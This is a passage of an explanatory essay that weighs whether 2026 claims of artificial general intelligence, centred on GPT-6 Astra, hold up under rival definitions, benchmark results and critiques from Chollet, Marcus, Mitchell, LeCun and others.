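# Does AGI hype outrun the evidence? Narrow gains, general agency and the human input behind AI

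## What is claimed when AGI is said to have arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as playing chess or recognising speech. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies name AGI as a goal, but no definition is generally accepted. Definitions differ on which tasks count, how well the machine must do them and how much help it may have. In 2026 senior figures at OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, but what they were claiming depends a good deal on the definition used.

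OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He spoke mostly about hindsight, guessing that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at about this time, and saying "I think it might be about this model". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him more plainly as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there".

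He also conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from The New Stack quoted in Siegler's (2026) *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The term used to carry legal weight because AGI would trigger a clause in an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, but Brockman said that this link no longer exists. OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

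Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, was less guarded and declared on 6 September that AGI was here. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman "I think we've achieved AGI", but Fridman had defined AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Huang then qualified his claim by noting that Fridman had not said the company must last, and by putting the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. On an earnings call in August he called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, a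 limit that is hard to reconcile with the word "general".

### Where the term comes from

The ambition is older than the phrase. Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines could think, and the researchers who founded the field later that decade expected to build machines with the full range of human abilities. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a discussion of fully automated military production and operations. (Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) puts the coinage in the mid-20th century, which fits the ambition better than the words.)

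By the 1990s most AI researchers had retreated to separate problems with checkable results. Ben Goertzel, who wanted to work on general intelligence, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "people thought you were a nutcase" for talking about real thinking machines. Around 2002 he and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, brought the term "AGI" into wider use. Goertzel needed a book title and a name that could bring together a scattered community. His own definition, quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was created. Peter Voss, another member of the group, defined AGI more briefly to Fortune (2025) as a system that could learn to "reliably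 perform any cognitive task that a competent human can".

Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI began in late 2015 with the stated mission of developing AGI for the benefit of all, and it added its own economic definition in 2018. Meanwhile, the meaning narrowed, partly because progress in robotics was slow. According to Science News, the term went from covering any task a human can do, including making coffee or fixing a car, to tasks a person could do at a computer, and then to most of the economically valuable tasks a person could do at a computer.

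Some people also now use the term AGI for something more demanding than its original meaning. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who use the term now mean superhuman intelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. Goertzel and his colleagues regarded superhuman intelligence as a later stage. Someone who hears that AGI has arrived may therefore imagine something much easier or much harder to achieve than what they meant by the term.

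### Four definitions

The most exact definition comes from Legg and Marcus Hutter, who published it in 2007 in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), taken over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that picks the next action from everything observed so far.
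- μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A reward is a number that records how well the agent is doing.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ on some fixed reference computer.
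- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. An agent earns a high score only by doing well across many environments, so breadth is part of the measure. The measure also has serious drawbacks. No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score of a real system, and tests can at best approximate it. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer. Finally, the formula has no term for the data or computing power an agent consumes. An agent that needs a warehouse of chips gets the same score as one that needs a laptop if they collect the same rewards.

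OpenAI's charter uses a definition closer to the labour market, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard takes this to mean that a system must both be capable across many kinds of work and do that work without a person directing each action. The definition does not specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, or whether "humans" means the average worker or the best one. It also seems to include physical work, which is a large category.

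In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid for classifying AI systems. The rows compare a system's performance with that of people. The columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are theirs and date from 2023.

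| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | human crowd work through a computer |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
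| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent. A system could therefore reach a high level of AGI on their grid even if a person directs its every step. Under the OpenAI charter, such a system would not be AGI.

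The informal definition of AGI, which most people use, is a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It is attractive because it needs no explanation, but it doesn't specify whether "a human" means a typical adult, an expert or humanity as a whole, or how many exceptions "almost" allows.

### How a current system works

Astra and its rivals are built around a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The network is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, a program feeds the network passages from a very large body of mostly human-made text and other data. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make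 the actual next fragment more probable. Predicting well takes more than grammar, since a model that can finish a sentence about a chemical reaction must have learned something about chemistry.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the choices behind high scores more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores reflect which answers human raters prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's work, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means training a model to act as people intend. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen,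 2026) explains that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach the model to connect information and carry out longer and longer tasks. An OpenAI researcher also told reporters that earlier models had played a large part in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company.

A trained model only takes in text or images and outputs text. To act on anything, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. Suppose someone asks for a set of customer records to be updated. The harness sends the model the request and a screenshot, and the model outputs an action, such as a click at a certain place. The harness performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is done or the harness reaches a limit. The industry calls a model running in such a loop an agent. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating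 a computer, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, which is long enough for many turns.

The harness can change results a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% when the harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and 99.9% when the harness kept it. Claims about what a model can do are nearly always about the model combined with a particular harness.

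### Generality, performance and agency

Much of the disagreement over AGI comes from confusing three properties that vary separately. Generality is the range of tasks and situations a system can handle. Performance is how well it does each one. Agency is the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps, adapting to what happens.

A pocket calculator beats everyone alive at long division but can do almost nothing else, so it has very high performance and almost no generality. It also has no agency, since it only returns one answer per request. Morris and colleagues place it at Level 0 because they do not count it as AI. A chess engine is just as narrow, but it has limited agency because it pursues a goal for dozens of moves within a game and changes its plan when the opponent makes an unexpected move. Setting its own goals would be a stronger form of agency, but the engine did not choose chess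 and cannot give up the goal of winning. An early chatbot was much more general than the chess engine but had less agency. It would try a poem, a recipe or a tax question, often badly, and after each reply it waited for the next message.

Agüera y Arcas uses this distinction to argue that AGI has already arrived. If AGI means generality, he argues, "We got AGI when we started to have language". He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University made the same case in a 2023 essay, arguing that language models could already do things for which nobody had directly trained them. In his view, predicting the next word is a special task because whoever masters it can respond to an open-ended range of requests. Musser objects that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, so language and general ability are separable in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that language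 models have no such clean division. Even if he is right, his argument establishes breadth but offers little evidence of quality. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, would also require a truly intelligent system to learn better than people do from far less reading, a condition that none of the four definitions above includes.

### One system, four verdicts

Astra makes a convenient test case, since both September declarations concerned it.

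Legg and Hutter's measure produces a number that nobody can compute, and no value of it marks the point where AGI begins. A tester could run Astra and a group of people through a large sample of environments, weight the simple ones more heavily and compare the totals. The tester would need a defensible way to draw the sample, and would have to decide whether the harness counts as part of the agent, because the formula scores whatever chooses the actions.

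Under OpenAI's own charter, the claim is unproven, and the available figures lean against it. Astra completes 72.6% of tasks on a subset of OSWorld 2.0, against 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scores 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows across several applications. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra well below where Sol had stood on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. On these numbers, Astra can do a fair amount of office work alone but fails at a lot of it. They don't settle whether it meets the charter's definition, because judging "outperform" requires human workers' scores on the same tasks, and judging "most" requires an estimate of how much of the economy's work those tasks represent.

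Astra is AGI on the *Levels of AGI* grid, but so was the ChatGPT of 2023, which was rated "Emerging". METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, summarises that rating as working across many domains but performing below the median skilled person in most of them. It is unclear whether Astra has reached the higher "Competent" rating. It scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which is far beyond the median skilled adult, but a general rating cannot rest on one subject. Settling the question would require a percentile against skilled adults for each task on a broad, agreed list, and *Levels of AGI* does not provide that list.

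Under the informal definition, whether Astra counts as AGI depends on who is judging. Someone who counts the kinds of request it handles competently will probably say yes, while someone who looks for ordinary abilities it lacks needs only a few good examples to say no. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark sounds like an argument for AGI under the informal definition, and the second like an argument against. Settling the question would require a list of human cognitive tasks, a named group of people for comparison, and a rule for how many failures are too many.

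*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) carries out a similar exercise. It uses five families of definition to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions that place a system on a scale of capabilities, profile it as a psychologist would profile a person, or measure how efficiently it learns new skills did not. The claim could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The paper is a preprint whose sole author did all the scoring, and its evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may already be out of date. The overall pattern, in which current systems meet some criteria for AGI but not others, is harder to dismiss. A commentator on Mondaq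 found something similar within a single scheme of four thresholds: current systems had met the one for reasoning, had a long way to go on acting in the world, and fell short on inner experience and on moral and social behaviour.

Aguilera Briones concludes that better evidence about capabilities may not end the dispute, because the rival definitions measure different things and rest on different values. That seems right for the informal definition but too pessimistic for the charter and the grid. Both name quantities that someone could measure, at least roughly, once the parties agreed on a list of tasks and a human comparison group.

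Apart from the dispute over the term AGI, there are three competing views of the systems themselves. Critics of the tests argue that high scores show how well systems perform the tasks tested but do not establish general intelligence. Others hold that the real path to AGI is for systems to handle a wider range of tasks and work on their own for longer, as they are now doing, whether or not Astra has reached AGI. A third view is that much of the apparent intelligence comes from people, through the human culture in the training data and the paid work of those who write, rank and check material for the models.

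## The case that test scores do not show general intelligence

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published an article which argued that large language models already have human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, based this on how the models perform across a series of increasingly demanding tests. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disagreed. They sent the journal a short reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and Marcus posted a longer version in his newsletter. The argument of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, runs roughly as follows:

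- AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of situations, including new ones.
- A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train a system for it.
- Two systems can give the same answers by very different processes, so the answers alone do not reveal whether a system can judge, correct its own errors or generalise reliably.
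- High scores, even on many benchmarks, are therefore not enough to establish AGI.

This conclusion is about what test scores can prove. It would hold even if a machine with general intelligence existed, since such a machine would presumably score well too. Showing that AGI has not arrived requires further claims about where current systems fall short, and the essay makes several.

### What AGI used to mean

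Quattrociocchi and colleagues take the original meaning of AGI from Legg and Hutter's formula and Goertzel's work. They complain that later writers weakened it, first by equating AGI with broad success on tests and then by defining it in economic terms. They are only partly right about the history. Goertzel did require a system to learn to solve problems that were unknown when people built it. But Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 when discussing automated production and military operations, so its earliest use already reflected an interest in what machines could take over from people.

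Legg and Hutter's definition supports this case but also limits it. Their formula adds up the rewards an agent collects, regardless of how it collects them. Anyone who adopts their definition can object that a benchmark samples very few environments, but cannot deny a system general intelligence because its inner workings differ from ours.

Even if the meaning has shifted, that proves less than the essay suggests, because showing that Chen and colleagues use a lower standard than Goertzel did would not show which standard is right. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), who also reject Chen and colleagues' conclusion, point out in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that rival definitions of intelligence may answer different questions that use the same word.

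### What a score measures

The claim that tests are narrow and trainable has better support. The essay cites chatbots such as Eugene Goostman, which reportedly passed versions of the Turing test by relying on conversational tricks and inexpert judges. It also cites a 2025 study of medical models that stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. A model that answers correctly without the information needed to work out the answer must be getting it some other way, and readers can't tell this from the score.

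The essay's economic evidence is weaker. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is a forecast, and slow adoption could keep the gains small even if the systems were very capable.

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe the underlying problem as the difference between closed and open worlds. An exam question or a coding problem comes with a clear specification. People often show their intelligence when goals conflict, information is partial and nobody has defined success. Most benchmarks leave out these conditions.

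Even with better specification, a test score would always be the joint product of capacity and exposure, according to Subasioglu and Subasioglu. A model that fails a test may lack the ability in question or may not have encountered the material in training, and a model that passes may have encountered much of it. Similarly, nobody thinks a competent adult unintelligent because she cannot answer questions about a subject she has never encountered. The two also argue that a series of tests is only as valid as the tests in it. More tests would not help Chen and colleagues if the same training data had prepared the model for all of them.

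Exposure to a test's tasks during training could explain a high score, but that does not show that it explains any particular one. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by writing new tasks after a model's training has ended, or by changing familiar ones. The objection is therefore strongest against old, public tests and weakens as tasks become less predictable.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

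François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had made this objection more precise several years earlier in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and argues that only the second is intelligence. Developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data.

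His example is a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and answers each new situation with the response stored for the most similar old one. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, although it barely generalises. Something similar happened with OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

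Skill at chess seems like good evidence of intelligence because in people it is. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program may have acquired the same skill by a method that is useless for anything else.

Chollet turns the idea into a formula. In simplified form, each task contributes to a system's intelligence the amount

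skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the full measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks people value. Skill is the system's average result on test situations. The other three terms refer to the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system holds before training. Experience is the relevant new information that practice supplies, measured against the same program. Generalisation difficulty is the share that remains to be found even with the starting system and the simplest program that does perfectly in practice.

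Suppose two systems learn a made-up card game, and the shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 100 bits of relevant knowledge. System A gains another 200 bits by playing a few games, while System B gains 800 by playing millions. Assume for simplicity that generalisation has to supply the rest, which is 700 bits for A and 100 for B. Both systems then win 90% of their test games.

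| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 0.9 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.1 |

Systems A and B score the same on a benchmark that records only wins, but A scores 21 times higher on Chollet's measure. The difference would matter if someone changed a rule of the game, because A has already shown that it can fill large gaps in its knowledge, while B has hardly had to.

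Nobody can do this calculation for a real language model, because the length of the shortest adequate program is not computable in general and companies do not publish their full training data. Chollet's measure also depends on which tasks are included. He regards general intelligence as a matter of degree within some range of tasks and thinks it unsound to aim for AGI in an absolute sense, so his theory also gives little support to a flat denial that language models have general intelligence.

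*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. For an employer, skill acquired inefficiently may be as good as any other. Chollet grants that performance is the right measure when one wants only the specified task done. Under OpenAI's economic definition, a system that learned its skills inefficiently could still count as AGI, provided the work did not change in ways its training had not covered.

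Chollet's distinction has held up better than the judgement in his 2019 paper that deep learning systems, which include language models, were conceptually similar to a lookup table. He allowed that later methods might generalise more strongly. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzle test he introduced in the same paper, are a reason not to apply that judgement to current systems without fresh evidence.

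### The same answers by different processes

In 1964 two psychologists reported that pigeons could learn to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use this case to argue that behaviour is a poor guide to what produces it. They then discuss an experiment that Quattrociocchi himself worked on.

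Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six language models, among them GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, to label 2,286 English-language news sites reliable or unreliable based on their home pages. They compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites against published criteria. Depending on the model, the labels matched for 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. The models did worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini called 32% of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models made more of these errors on right-leaning sites than on others.

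The researchers then gave the models only a site's web address. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of the models' agreement with the experts therefore did not depend on reading the page.

A second experiment compared how people and AI agents judge the reliability of news sites. Fifty Italian adults without training in fact-checking chose five of six criteria for judging a site and ranked them. They then browsed six sites, reading up to two articles on each, and judged whether each site was reliable. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash went through similar steps, and the comparison covered 27 sites. Both groups put factual accuracy first. The agents consistently ranked transparent ownership among the top three criteria, while the participants rarely chose it and gave more weight to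 manipulative language and professional writing. The agents also labelled as unreliable 77% of the sites that the participants trusted.

The published article does not support the essay's account of this experiment, in which models often matched human evaluators while using different criteria, and people withheld judgement under uncertainty while the models answered confidently. Participants had to answer yes or no, and the main text reports no measure of confidence. The models matched NewsGuard's experts, whose reasoning the researchers did not observe. The researchers did observe the choices of lay participants, but those participants disagreed with the models, and their verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The experiment therefore does not show two groups reaching the same answers in different ways.

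The difference in criteria does not clearly count against the models either, since Loru and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers, unlike most people, look into who is behind a site. The article attributes the models' choices to word associations learned in training and the participants' choices to deliberation, but its evidence about the models' reasoning consists of keywords and rankings that the models produced, which are further outputs. The test with bare web addresses is the most informative. A newspaper editor would also recognise many of the names, so relying on memory does not show a lack of intelligence, but good results on well-known sites are weak evidence of how a model would assess an unfamiliar one.

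The general point holds despite the weak example, because Chollet's lookup table is enough to show that good answers need not come from good reasoning. Whether this matters depends on what one wants to know. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces Chen and colleagues' claim to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by the role they play, not the material that realises them. Functionalists need not treat outward behaviour as conclusive, because two systems can behave alike in a test while their internal states play quite different roles.

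Subasioglu and Subasioglu draw a more useful distinction between *human-like* intelligence, which works the way ours does, and *human-level* intelligence, which achieves what ours does. A machine could have either without the other. If AGI means human-level ability, working in an unfamiliar way counts against a system only to the extent that it makes the system fail in situations the test left out. Researchers can check for those failures by testing the system in those situations.

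### From narrow progress to general intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks it is a mistake to take each improvement in test scores as another step towards AGI, as many people do. They find the rise in scores over time more impressive than any single set of scores. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI, and the first is to suppose that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

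Commentators called the chess computer Deep Blue a first step towards an AI revolution, and later said much the same of IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle for AI had always been common sense.

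The other three fallacies help explain why the mistake is so tempting:

- People assume that what is easy for them is easy for machines. Playing chess turned out to be much easier to automate than walking down a crowded pavement.
- Researchers describe programs in words borrowed from human minds, such as "learn" and "understand". They name tests in the same hopeful way, so that a high score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation produced headlines about machines that understood language better than people.
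- Many assume that intelligence resides entirely in the brain and could do without a body.

Mitchell's warning shows that progress on narrow tasks need not lead to general intelligence, but it doesn't show that it never will. It also fits Deep Blue, which could only play chess, better than it fits current models. Fletcher and Khan share her doubts about benchmarks, but acknowledge that a single system can now perform plausibly in a wide range of contexts, which is new. AI systems have therefore progressed in the range of tasks they can handle as well as in how well they perform them, though it remains unclear how well they cope outside that range.

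Yann LeCun, whose research helped lay the foundations of modern neural networks, told Annelies Gamble that today's language models are useful and have a market but will not lead to human-level intelligence (Gamble, *AI for the Real World*). In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He argues that they lack an understanding of the world, and that learning to predict sequences of discrete tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text, does not provide one. NYU (2026) summarises his alternative as a shift to designs that better understand and reason about the physical world.

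LeCun's idea of intelligence is close to Chollet's. According to the German trade site etailment, he defines it as the ability to solve new problems, and cites the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that people show intelligence when they have to act without the knowledge they need. By that standard, he could turn out to be wrong about language models. If they came to handle thoroughly unfamiliar situations as well as people do, it would be hard to argue that they lacked the relevant kind of understanding. His objection also applies to only one way of building AI, so another could still succeed.

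### The claim that no machine can do it

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an October paper that defends their earlier book. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. They say human intelligence is the product of a complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, depends on its context, never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only in part and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no computer program can reproduce what these systems do.

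The formal core of the argument is *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. The argument uses a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a single gambler who wins and loses equally often shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, a typical gambler who began with $100 has about 50 cents, although the average over all gamblers exceeds $13,000.

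Machine learning relies on past cases to stand for future ones. Training reduces a model's average error on the examples it has seen:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is one of n inputs, yᵢ is the correct output for it, and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from yᵢ. R̂ is meant to approximate R, the expected error on new cases. Standard theory supports this approximation if the old and new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in a non-ergodic world they never do, so a small training error guarantees nothing about later performance.

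They answer two objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, which mathematicians have proved. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right network, and it assumes a fixed function to approximate, and they deny that one exists. The second is that the brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any such system. They reply that this is an unproven conjecture, and that nobody could measure the state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles to begin the simulation. They add that even a perfect copy of one brain would reproduce only one path through an unpredictable world.

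Landgrebe and Smith's argument proves less than they claim, because a machine without a guarantee of success may still succeed. People also learn from a limited past and face a future that differs from it, and they manage without a guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith even define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to such processes without preparation. They are strict materialists, so they accept that a physical system can do this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings. They would need to show why a machine could not do it too.

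It is also unclear why AGI would require a model of a whole human being, since chess programs play well without imitating a grandmaster's brain. The last reply about simulation seems to fail because a person's life is also only one of many possible paths through an unpredictable world. A copy that coped as well as the original person would be just as intelligent, even if it could not forecast anything.

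They are more careful about benchmarks. They report evidence that popular tests have flawed questions and that answers have leaked into training data, but they deny that this proves their thesis, because a faulty test cannot show whether an ability is present or absent. They also accept that models make smaller but measurable progress on tests designed to resist leaks.

They make one testable prediction, that models will fail tests that are continually renewed and kept out of training because they cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any request a few dozen words long is a new sequence and models answer such requests all the time. The prediction is presumably about sequences of an unfamiliar *kind*, so it needs a way to identify them.

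### Claims that can go out of date

Chollet's distinction does not depend on which model is the latest, and neither does the point that different processes can produce similar answers. The essay's reasons for saying that AGI has not arrived do depend on the model, because they are empirical claims about particular systems, and each new release can change them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2026, language models lacked persistent goals, struggled with long chains of reasoning and depended heavily on humans to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes.

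The claim about goals could mean that a model cannot keep pursuing a goal someone has given it. Whether that is true depends on the harness as well as the model, because the harness can store the goal and supply it again at every turn. A tester can measure how often the model and harness together lose track of the goal. The claim could also mean that models do not choose their own goals. Choosing goals is a stronger form of agency, which OpenAI's definition does not clearly require.

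Weakness on long tasks is easier to measure, but "struggle" has no defined threshold. Astra, released about seven months after the essay, works through many steps on OSWorld 2.0's computer tasks but fails more than a quarter of the subset it attempted. Whether it still counts as struggling depends on how long the tasks are and how often a skilled person would fail them.

The claim that AI agents rely on human help combines several claims. One is that people have to check and correct an agent's work. Researchers could count how often this happens, and the number could fall quickly. OpenAI already says that earlier models did much of the supervision during Astra's training. Another claim is that people set the agent's tasks, which is harder to interpret. People usually set a task because they want that work done, so this does not show that the agent was unable to find one itself.

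## The case that wider tasks and longer independent work are the path to AGI

People more optimistic about current systems tend to take one of two positions. Some think general intelligence has already arrived, because language models can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words. Others think AGI comes by degrees, as systems handle more kinds of work for longer and with less help. The two positions are easy to confuse because both groups see breadth as a real achievement. But the positions need different evidence, and the groups disagree about whether agency matters.

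### Breadth without special training

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, compares the chatbots of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and awkward by later standards, but it could follow loops and conditional instructions, so people could program it for jobs that earlier machines could not do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that the chatbots of 2023 were likewise already general rather than narrow, even though they made many mistakes.

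Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call a system narrow if engineers chose its tasks in advance. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments. A system trained on twenty chosen tasks would still be narrow. Language models differ because they can pick up a task from a few worked examples or just a description in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest asking a model for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". A model that can do this has probably gone beyond what its designers had in mind.

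They conclude that the leading models were competent at nearly any information task that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and on which performance can be quantified. The last condition excludes many tasks that have no agreed score, such as running a department well or deciding which research question is worth a year's work.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that a model may pass an exam because it was trained narrowly for that exam, so they base their case on unfamiliar tasks. They say a system can refute the empirical criticism that a method will not work by passing a well-constructed test. But they reject the prescriptive criticism that a system must work in a certain way to count as AGI, whatever it achieves. If the wrong systems pass a test, they say, someone should improve the test.

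This is a reasonable rule for anyone who wants to know what a system can do. But outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they rarely know how unfamiliar a task was. The evidence on this point is better now than it was in 2023. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes how players of ARC-AGI-3 receive no instructions and must work out the goal and the rules by exploring. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player. A puzzle game is still a small environment with a definite solution, but memorised answers are unlikely to explain that result.

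### The inference from behaviour

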